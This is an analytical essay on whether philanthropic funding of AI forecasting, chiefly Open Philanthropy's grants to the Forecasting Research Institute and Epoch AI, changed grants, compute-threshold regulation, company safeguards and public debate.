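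This is a stated reason, and the best-documented case of funded forecasting affecting a funder's own grants. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, adds that his staff heard the tournament had played a part in the launch. The citation was not entirely independent, though, because Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, was among the outsiders who commented on a draft of the call.

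There is no evidence that the spending depended on the tournament, and there are other explanations for it. Cotra (2023) announced the call in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, citing surprisingly rapid progress in language models such as GPT-4. She later told 80,000 Hours that she had wanted to base technical grants on a worked-out view of which research would help and why. Both motives would have existed without the tournament. The tournament probably affected which benchmarks Open Philanthropy asked for more than whether it paid for any.

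The $25 million also overstates what the tournament was worth to the funder, because the money would otherwise have gone to other grants. If the benchmarks did 10% more good per dollar than the grants they displaced, and the tournament deserves a tenth of the credit, its contribution was worth $250,000 of ordinary grants. That is slightly less than Open Philanthropy had paid to plan the tournament.

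On the same day, Open Philanthropy launched a companion call for other research into AI's effects, such as trials, polls and expert forecasts. Coefficient Giving says it closed that call in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants. One grant funded an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic impact, almost certainly the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. If so, the institute received about half of the money from this smaller call.

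### Forecasts made to order

Cotra also carried out a small forecasting exercise before launching the calls. She thought the benefits of better benchmarks outweighed the risk that they would help companies build dangerous AI sooner. But when any one of several people can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic person will tend to take it, even if most of the others think it harmful. To guard against this, Cotra surveyed 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing AI risk. Of the 30 who replied, 25 favoured the calls or leaned that way, and one leaned against.

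The survey was cheap and concerned a decision that Cotra was about to make. If most respondents had disagreed with her, she might well not have gone ahead. The same can't be said of most questions on a public platform. Because the respondents agreed with her, there is no way to know whether disagreement would have stopped her.

Less is public about the forecasts the funder bought. Rosenberg says the institute has completed research Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants. Open Philanthropy also hired the Swift Centre to forecast the prospects of alternative proteins. The forecasting team Tereick led was responsible for managing forecasting services for colleagues. Javier Prieto had already measured the accuracy of grantmakers' predictions about their own grants.

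Commenting on Tereick's 2024 announcement, Ozzie Gooen took it as a good sign that Open Philanthropy kept paying for predictions on its own questions. This is reasonable but weak evidence, because organisations often buy advice they don't follow. Another commenter, Nick Whitaker, doubted that the funder's own needs could explain the grants. He argued that if Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know when advanced AI would arrive, it could have subsidised betting markets on that question or paid for direct research. Its large grants to platforms make more sense as an attempt to help other people make decisions.

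### A guess about all altruistic money

Oliver Habryka guessed that timelines research had shifted more altruistic money than any other research. He was including many donors besides Open Philanthropy, and said this research had been "highly decision-relevant" to a large number of effective altruists. His guess is weaker evidence than a grantmaker's account of their own decisions, because he was describing other people's decisions and gave no figures.

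It could still be right, because even a small influence on such large budgets would affect a lot of money. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. If research on timelines accounts for 5% of that, it will have influenced more than $50 million of spending in one year, which is more than Open Philanthropy had reported spending on its entire forecasting portfolio.

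As a counterexample, a reader writing as SuperDuperForecasting doubted that superforecasters had changed how effective altruists spend their money, even though superforecasters worry much less about human extinction than most effective altruists do. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk was an eighth of the AI experts'. A funder that accepted this estimate would have had to value AI grants far less, but Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown about sixfold since 2024.

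A forecast that agrees with a funder's strategy is poor evidence of influence, because the funder might have spent the money anyway. The tournament's low risk estimates were a better test because they conflicted with the funder's strategy, and there is little sign that they changed any budget. The funder may have been right to discount the superforecasters, who underestimated AI's progress for years.

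### Yudkowsky's charge

Open Philanthropy's forecasts could also have made its grants worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for more than two decades, believes they did. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that Open Philanthropy and its allies at Oxford overestimated how far off advanced AI was and underestimated how likely it was to be fatal. He believed that these views were "in control of funding" and that the organisation promoted them over better ones.

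His main example on timing was Cotra's 2020 report, which gave a median of about 2050. On danger, he cited a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into steps, estimated the probability of each and multiplied them. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Six steps at 60% each multiply to just under 5%, while six at 80% multiply to 26%, so a modest bias towards low estimates at every step greatly reduces the final figure.

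Yudkowsky's direct evidence that these reports affected grants is his recollection of what Open Philanthropy staff told him in person. He recalled them saying that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that this kind of view would decide whether MIRI got money. He was a disappointed critic with a stake in the outcome, but also one of the few outsiders who could have heard this. He published the post because he had been repeating the charge in private and wanted to give those he was accusing a chance to answer.

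He asked them for evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that people with timelines shorter than 30 years or risk estimates above 10% had controlled substantial funding. He would also accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Invitations to give a talk or freedom to argue in meetings would not count, because he thought an organisation could tolerate dissent without letting it affect its funding decisions.

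### The replies

Several people who knew Open Philanthropy's AI staff disputed his account of their beliefs. One wrote that many of the staff had expected AI within 30 years and put the risk above 10%. This person thought most of the AI safety money had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the two reports implied, because many staff believed grants could do more good in those scenarios.

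A late median date is compatible with that strategy. Suppose, hypothetically, that a funder sees a 20% chance of short timelines and thinks a dollar does five times as much good if timelines are short. The short scenarios then contribute 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 units of expected value and the long ones 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The funder should aim most of its money at short timelines, although it thinks them unlikely. Long timelines would take priority only if the probability of short ones fell below one in six, about 17%. A report with a median of 2050 could therefore have left the funder's priorities unchanged or reversed them, depending on how much probability it assigned to the next decade or two.

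If this reply is correct, it meets Yudkowsky's test. But the writer offered it as a general sense of where the money went and admitted not quite knowing how to measure that. Yudkowsky answered that officials who think a problem is distant, but fund research on it just in case, tend to get papers that do more harm than good. The other side said this described the staff poorly. Both accounts are testimony, and neither includes a list of grants.

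The published figures had also begun to change before ChatGPT's release. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, then 18 years away, that August. Late in the year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who confidently put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Two of Yudkowsky's main examples had therefore passed his own threshold before his cut-off. He would reply that publishing an estimate does not amount to controlling a budget.

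His claim about Oxford looks wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord reported that in 2017 he asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their AI timelines. Their eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. William MacAskill admitted that his own timelines had been wrong at the time, but said that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had expected AI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that most people around the organisation had shorter timelines than Cotra's report. These replies address the charge about beliefs better than the charge about money, because the Oxford researchers did not run Open Philanthropy's grants.

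Others disputed that the estimates were bad. One reader pointed out that advanced AI had not yet arrived and no catastrophe had occurred. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra had meant AI that could make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, and that his own median estimate for such AI was still about 2045. This is a better defense of the report than of a funder who used it, because AI that can help someone attack a power grid could arrive long before the economy grows at that rate.

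Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, thought Yudkowsky was overstating a real difference of opinion. He had seen the reports as "earnest attempts" to work out what was true and to let others check the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest but thought they had not understood how hard it is for an organisation to avoid beliefs that suit its funders and friends.

As further evidence, Yudkowsky pointed to Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, saying that all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. He is nearly right, since at least five of the six winners Schukraft announced argued for one or the other. But the contest took place after ChatGPT's release, and the judges reported that the winning essays had not changed their views very much. The contest is better evidence of which arguments the judges liked than of how grants were made.

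Open Philanthropy might have been even less prepared for what happened if it had relied on a panel of skilled generalists instead. One respondent recalled that Cotra's report had forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025, whereas the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

### How grants were actually made

Cotra's account suggests that the reports influenced individual grants less than their critics and defenders assume. She told 80,000 Hours that between 2015 and 2022 most decisions on technical safety grants were based on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. A grantmaker using such rules can approve the same applicant whether AI is expected in 2035 or 2050.

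Cotra, who wrote the timelines report, made no grants in those years. She first led grantmaking only after FTX collapsed in November 2022, when Open Philanthropy offered emergency help to people who had lost promised money. She made about 50 grants in six weeks. The previous grantmakers in technical safety had all left by then, some for FTX's foundation, and Cotra took over the area in late 2023.

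She called this way of choosing grants reasonable but unsatisfying, and wanted a fuller account of how each line of research would help prevent a catastrophe. In her experience, working out such an account changed the details of her decisions and let her help researchers find better versions of their ideas. She said the case against doing this is that it takes months, during which little money goes out, and that afterwards reasonable people still disagree and the funder spreads its money across different approaches much as it would have at the start. A critic of the benchmark call, she said, could argue that the same effort would have let her fund twice as much research across ten areas.

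A report can affect a funder's strategy only if someone with authority reads it and cares about the answer. At Open Philanthropy, that person was mainly Karnofsky for several years, and the demand for deep research came largely from him. According to Cotra, he wanted to understand timelines and the ways AI might take over, and argued with her about the substance. She thought that under different leaders the organisation would probably have paid an outside group to do such work, if it happened at all. She said the leadership's interest in it faded somewhat when he left.

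Even if funders choose researchers by rules of thumb, timelines could still affect larger decisions, such as how much to spend on AI and how quickly. But the largest of those decisions came before the timelines research. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, put the potential risks of advanced AI at the top of the list four years before Cotra circulated her draft. In a background essay from the same year, he named the technical advisers he had spoken to most as Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, friends he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell. He warned that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample. Conversations with a few well-informed friends seem to have played a larger part in starting the AI programme than any research the organisation later paid for.

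### Spending and the dates of the reports

If the reports influenced funders' budgets, spending should have changed after they were published but before the release of ChatGPT led others to similar conclusions. The table lists the main forecasts and events alongside what is known about spending.

| Year | Forecasts and events | Open Philanthropy's AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky announces a change of mind on AI risk | Grants to AI Impacts and to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
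| 2017 | Oxford staff give a middle date of 2034 | Grant to OpenAI |
| 2020 | Cotra's draft, with a median of about 2050 | Trouble finding enough good AI grants, which lasts into 2022 |
| 2021 | Carlsmith's 5% estimate | First large forecasting grant, for the Maryland platforms |
| 2022 | Cotra's revision to 2040; the tournament; ChatGPT | Assets fall by about half; new commitments paused |
| 2023 | Davidson's report on the speed of AI progress; GPT-4 | Pause lifted, with a higher bar for grants; benchmark call opens |
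| 2024 | | $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | | $351 million |
| 2026 | Forecasting Fund closes | More than $1 billion expected |

Open Philanthropy's spending is hardest to interpret in the years that matter most for Yudkowsky's charge. From 2020 to 2022, it had more money for AI than projects it wanted to fund, so if its staff had adopted shorter timelines, they would still have had much the same applicants to choose from. Its assets then fell, and it paused new commitments. Its beliefs could easily have changed without affecting total spending, and the annual figures in the table start too late to help.

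Spending roughly doubled in 2025 and is set to almost triple in 2026. The funder may have come to expect advanced AI soon, or it may have seen the products improve, had more money after Meta's share price recovered, and found more projects to support. We can't tell from the timing which of these causes were responsible. The only specific event staff cited as prompting the 2023 benchmark call was the arrival of models like GPT-4, which suggests that visible progress was at least one cause.

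Publication dates are a poor guide to when research could have influenced a funder, because the funder's staff can read a report long before the public does. Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had worked on the underlying model said that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features and answering reviewers. Open Philanthropy could therefore have acted on the findings a year before the public saw them.

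Open Philanthropy's published views may also have differed from those of its advisers. A participant in the debate remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the organisation, who took short timelines seriously but asked for secrecy. They feared that saying so openly would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If that recollection is accurate, critics and defenders who argue from the published reports may both be relying on the wrong evidence.

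A single grant can be equally ambiguous evidence of what a funder forecast. Open Philanthropy's staff could have supported OpenAI in 2017 because they thought AI was close and wanted influence over a leading laboratory, or because they thought AI was distant and saw little danger in helping one.

### The Forecasting Fund's closure and Epoch AI's renewal

In February and March 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting programme, and by October it had begun a much larger grant to Epoch AI. The public record does not show that it made these changes because it had tested both judgmental forecasting and AI trend data and found only the data useful.

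Coefficient Giving announced the closure without explaining it. Tereick, who headed the programme, had expected it to take five to ten years before anyone could call it a success, and it lasted just over two. By that standard it closed too early to be judged, though a funder can reasonably stop sooner if early results are poor. Marcus Abramovitch's critical essay is unlikely to have been the cause, because he published it after the fund had closed.

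Another possible reason for the closure is that Coefficient Giving expected AI to make human forecasters unnecessary soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's tests had suggested that AI systems might catch up with the best humans within about a year. If those results persuaded Coefficient Giving, this would be an unusual case of forecasting research leading a funder to stop funding it. But Coefficient Giving also said it would support fewer AI forecasting tools than it had planned, which it had less reason to do if it expected those tools to replace human forecasters. The institute's announcement that AI had probably caught up came in July, after the closure.

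Coefficient Giving still says that its own grantmakers make forecasts. It could find forecasting useful internally and, without contradiction, doubt that grants were a good way to spread the practice elsewhere.

Epoch AI's grants have grown at nearly the same rate as the funder's whole AI budget. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it $8.57 million, or 2.4% of the $351 million it spent on technical safety, security and field-building. Epoch AI's three awards in 2026 come to at most about 2.6% of that year's expected total. Coefficient Giving clearly wants much more of Epoch AI's data, but there is no sign that it has come to value the data more highly relative to its other AI grants.

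A growing grant is evidence of influence only if the funder uses the research it pays for. Coefficient Giving could be funding Epoch AI's data mainly for governments and the public, and might then greatly increase the grant without using the data itself. Muehlhauser's statement is the reason to think it does use the data. Stronger evidence would be a grant whose size or timing changed when the new timelines analysis was finished.

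### Other funders

There is less evidence about other philanthropists. Founders Pledge has funded forecasting, including the think tank grant that Lerner investigated, but this is not evidence that forecasts have changed its recommendations on AI, pandemics or war.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch AI two grants in 2026. The repeat funding suggests that the fund or its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, thinks the work is good. But Tallinn was already giving money to reduce AI risk when Epoch AI began, so his support for it could just as easily have come from his views on AI as shaped them.

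The FTX Future Fund collapsed before it had judged the entries to its essay competition. The competition would have supplied better evidence than the other examples, because the fund had published its starting probabilities and prize thresholds, and outsiders could have compared its grants before and after a winning essay.

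## Who else used the research, and whether that reduced risk

Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute claim influence well beyond philanthropy, among officials who can regulate AI and companies that can change how they build it. Officials and companies have clearly used the research, but it is much harder to find a decision that it changed. Some of these users also want to build powerful AI sooner.

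### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies training models above that threshold had to tell the government about their security measures and the results of their safety tests. According to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this was the first compute threshold in force. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

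Epoch AI would have been an obvious source for both numbers, because it publishes estimates for models whose developers keep the figure secret. One way to make such an estimate is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, each capable of roughly 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the run lasted three months (7.8 million seconds) at 35% of top speed, the total was

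25,000 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.35 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵

Chips usually run at 20% to 60% of their top speed in training, which would put GPT-4's total between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵. That whole range is above the European threshold and below the American one.

Both governments seem to have wanted that result. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recounts a briefing he attended where an official said the threshold would leave out current models but probably catch the next generation. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, the EU's negotiators "likely" chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models of the time.

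No public document shows that either government took its number from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the European study with three others, and they were evidently guessing where 10²⁵ came from. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites Epoch AI only for the cost of a training run of that size, tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* claims a "direct impact on government policies" but does not mention supplying a threshold, even though this would have been worth telling the donors it was appealing to. American officials could also have asked OpenAI for GPT-4's figure.

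Epoch AI could have indirectly influenced the EU's AI Act. In 2023 it advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose scientists had supported work on the Act since 2020. Epoch AI's data could therefore have reached negotiators before their final agreement that December.

The evidence is much better that Epoch AI helped people interpret the thresholds. Henshall used its estimates to tell readers that GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of the compute named in the American order and that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models would grow from GPT-4's level to the threshold in about 14 months. Epoch AI's staff also examined a lower threshold in the order, 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They found that one protein model already exceeded it, and that the order was unclear about models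 trained on a mixture of biological and other data.

The American threshold probably had little direct effect on risk. By April 2025, three months after the order ended, only about two publicly available models had passed 10²⁶ operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data. The rule also covered companies' plans for future models, but it cannot have produced many reports while it was in force.

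### Advice on moving the threshold

Sevilla and his co-authors recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They thought 10²⁵ would catch too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and they wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. These forecasts from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* show the difficulty:

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
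|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | about 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Even the higher threshold would soon cover several times as many models as Erben and colleagues wanted. They therefore suggested that regulators could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Their forecast of how many models would pass 10²⁵ by three dates in 2025 and 2026 was uncertain, with intervals that ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

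Later models have somewhat weakened the case for this advice. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. If the Commission had raised the threshold, it would no longer have presumed that those models posed systemic risk, though it could still have designated them individually under the Act. Erben and colleagues had warned that better algorithms, or improvements that took little compute after the main training run, could weaken the link between compute and ability. They still thought compute was the best measure available before a model's release.

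The study's recommendation might still have been right if a regulator with few staff learns more by examining 15 models closely than by glancing at 150. But the recommendation shows that a government can use good data, take expert advice and still end up with a rule that misses dangerous models. The study was only advice, and the Commission did not endorse its conclusions.

Opponents of compute thresholds have used Epoch AI's figures too. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) dismisses the thresholds as having "no basis in outcomes or technical reality" and calls the 10²⁶ threshold arbitrary. Several of the compute estimates in its table of models come from Epoch AI's Robi Rahman and colleagues. Supporters of neutral data hoped for this kind of use, but it also means the data did not settle the argument.

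### Other work for governments

Epoch AI has advised Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology since 2023. *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, which the department published before that year's international summit on AI safety, discusses Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI also gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on language models, and in 2025 it consulted for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the government. In 2026 it did technical consulting for the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

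The U.S. bureau responsible for export controls has cited Epoch AI's data, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*. The Congressional Budget Office discussed Epoch AI's report on whether training compute can keep growing until 2030. Epoch AI's staff have briefed members of Congress.

These records show that officials wanted the information, but they contain no example of a policy that resulted. Some of the best evidence may be private. Epoch AI prefers to make its work public, but it makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, says the institute has advised senior American national security officials and presented its work to the Congressional Budget Office and the US government's centre for testing AI, but he cannot share most of the details.

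### Forecasts of biological risk

The institute's clearest example of research that a company could act on is a study of whether AI will help people cause epidemics. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked them to estimate the annual chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, deliberately or by accident, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities.

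| Situation | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| The same, with screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove 1.1 percentage points of risk, more than 90% of the risk AI adds. Assuming an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, this reduction would prevent about 1,100 deaths a year on average, and more if the epidemic were larger. These figures are rough because the estimates are median opinions about events with almost no track record.

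The study is useful because it estimates the size of a danger separately from its date. Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. A company that relied on the predicted date would have prepared years too late. With the conditional estimates, it could have looked up the risk as soon as the test result came in and seen which safeguards the experts thought would help most.

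Rosenberg says the institute's work has informed frontier AI companies' scaling policies, the rules that tie a model's release to safeguards against its dangers. He believes it affected important decisions but has not named the companies or the changes they made. Outsiders have little evidence to check his claim against. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the institute published its study in July. The institute could have shared its results privately before then, but Anthropic also had its own tests to rely on.

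One critic replied that even if this were true, it would not be a great achievement, because companies' scaling policies are weak and companies would probably have behaved the same way without the advice. The critic added that the institute could have made the policies worse. Superforecasters in its 2022 tournament thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction, and a company could cite such estimates to justify weaker safeguards.

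Rosenberg replied that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and computer security risks and the safeguards against them. He said superforecasters and specialists had so far largely agreed on those subjects. This answers the criticism that the institute was passing on the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. But the agreement doesn't show that the advice was sound, because both groups can be wrong, as they were about the virology test.

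The direction of the error is also uncertain. Rosenberg acknowledges that most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, but he makes an exception for uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people perform a task such as laboratory work. If forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did, their estimates of biological risk could be too high. A company would then have adopted more safeguards than it needed, which is a much less harmful mistake than adopting too few.

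### Help for those racing ahead

Anyone can read public data, including people who want to develop powerful AI as fast as possible. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may advance AI, and cites its mathematics benchmark and its research on obstacles to larger training runs as examples. Its staff disagree about whether faster progress would be good for the world. Epoch AI chooses projects for their value to public understanding, and says some speed up AI while others slow it down.

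Two well-known works that cite Epoch AI's research use it in different ways. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in a contest for superintelligence. *AI 2027* described such a contest ending in disaster. Aschenbrenner later gave Epoch AI $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark.

Investors also use the research. The hedge fund Bridgewater has hired Epoch AI as a consultant, and Sequoia Capital's equities business paid it to study trends in reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good answers. Epoch AI found in 2024 that training compute could probably keep growing until 2030, by about 10,000 times in all. An official might read that finding as a warning to prepare, while an investor might read it as a reason to buy more chips.

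How much the research matters depends on what its readers would have known without it. The leading companies know their own training compute and test their own models, so they learn little about themselves from a public database, though they learn more about their competitors. Large investors can hire analysts, but most governments have few people who could produce these estimates. Officials therefore probably learn more from the research than the leading developers do. But better-informed officials will not necessarily reduce risk, and may decide that their country needs to develop AI faster.

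Companies can also use the research to manage risk. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Epoch AI that the company was using the method behind Epoch's capabilities index to understand internal models, and that this supported many kinds of decisions. Shah's colleagues were extending the method to forecast dangerous abilities, although he did not yet know whether they would use the results. If they do, the research might help the company recognize when to stop development, as well as measure its progress.

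### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath was about who had paid for the benchmark and who could see its problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, up from around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding at about the same time. In January 2025 someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding.

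Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, accepted the criticism. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the funding, or OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions, until around the time of the o3 announcement. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and it could not see a separate set of them.

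The complaint was that mathematicians who disliked OpenAI or feared faster AI progress had lost the chance to refuse, and that the public had lost a clean measurement, because a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it. For instance, it can check which of several experimental models does best and develop that one further.

Some of what Epoch AI did next supports its claim to independence. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, an unflattering result for its own client because it was lower than OpenAI had reported. The difference did not prove that OpenAI had cheated, since OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and an earlier set of problems. Epoch AI also held back 20 of the 50 harder problems that OpenAI had commissioned. Comparing a model's scores on those 20 with its scores on the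 other 30 can show whether access to the problems gave OpenAI an advantage.

Epoch AI continued to work for OpenAI and lists two more projects for it in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for verifying solutions to open problems. Google DeepMind commissioned the report on AI in 2030. Google DeepMind and xAI also each paid for tests of their models' mathematical ability. Epoch AI says it considers, for every project, whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes, and it has promised to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

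These rules would have prevented the secrecy over FrontierMath, but they offer less protection against subtler pressure. Editorial control of published work does not cover private advice, and a client can influence which questions researchers study without changing their answers. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so that it has more money if AI becomes very important. This hedge is sensible, but it gives the organisation a financial interest in the success of an industry it measures.

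### The move to Mechanize

In April 2025, Besiroglu and his colleagues left Epoch AI to start Mechanize and announced that they wanted to automate the whole economy. This dismayed some of Epoch AI's supporters. Philanthropists who feared rapid AI progress had paid the salaries of researchers who then used what they had learned to speed up that progress.

Mechanize's staff may not see it that way. Marcus Abramovitch, the critic of forecasting grants, works there and considers his work very important for AI safety. Besiroglu's co-founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had argued that transformative AI would arrive later than many people in the field expected, so they may have seen less danger in hastening it.

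Any funder that trains experts in AI takes this risk, because the experts can work wherever they like. Epoch AI's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to do safety research instead. But the departures weaken one argument for these grants, which assumes that people who understand AI's course better will want to slow it down or make it safer. Besiroglu and his colleagues understood the trends as well as almost anyone and drew the opposite conclusion.

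### Independence from the main funder

Companies probably have less financial influence over Epoch AI than Coefficient Giving does. Epoch AI reports raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and Coefficient Giving supplied more than 80% of that. The donations Epoch AI lists for the year, excluding one of undisclosed size, total nearly $10 million. Any client fees included in the $10.3 million would therefore make up at most about 3% of it, unless Epoch AI spreads grants over several years in its accounts.

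Epoch AI left its host charity in early 2025 and now has its own board. In January 2026 the four members were Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Cotra and Davidson. Cotra and Davidson wrote their reports on AI's course at Open Philanthropy, and they are well qualified to judge the research. But a board is supposed to notice when an organisation has become too close to its main funder, and half of this board came from the funder's staff or had shared its approach to the subject for years.

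No one has produced evidence that Coefficient Giving changed a finding. Epoch AI's researchers have publicly disagreed about how soon to expect transformative AI, and Coefficient Giving has no single view that they could adopt to please it. Its funding is more likely to influence the choice of subjects, because researchers who depend on one donor have reason to study what that donor considers important and to share its assumptions about what counts as a good argument. In its 2023 report, Epoch AI said it planned to find one or two more major funders to become more independent. But of the donations it lists for 2026, about $26 million came from Coefficient Giving and only about $650,000 from anyone else.

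Coefficient Giving funds many of the think tanks and safety groups that use Epoch AI's data, so several organisations that cite or praise a report may share a donor. Use by the Congressional Budget Office or the International Energy Agency is better evidence of wider trust, because neither depends on Coefficient Giving's money.

### What citations and testimonials can prove

A citation shows that a writer found a number useful enough to include. An official may have read the number before deciding, or an assistant may have added it afterwards to support the decision. Citations can still be evidence of who trusts a source. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a research group, told Epoch AI that people in federal policy circles in Washington regarded Epoch AI as free of the "motivated reasoning" they saw elsewhere in debates about AI. Her account is more direct evidence of its reputation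 for neutrality than a count of mentions would be.

The counts are unreliable. Epoch AI reported more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports for 2024. A year later it reported 107 for 2025 and said this was twice the 2024 number. Both statements can be true only if it changed what it counts as notable, so the figures cannot show whether its influence grew.

Epoch AI published ten testimonials with its report on 2025, chosen from a survey of people who use its work. Some respondents often cite Epoch AI in their writing, and one had turned its statistics into flashcards. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy group, used its database of computing clusters in a report that informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser described using its figures to estimate timelines. Shah gave the strongest example of influence, describing how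 Google DeepMind uses Epoch AI's methods in decisions about models. None of the ten named a decision they would have made differently without Epoch AI, which had good reason to publish such an answer if it received one.
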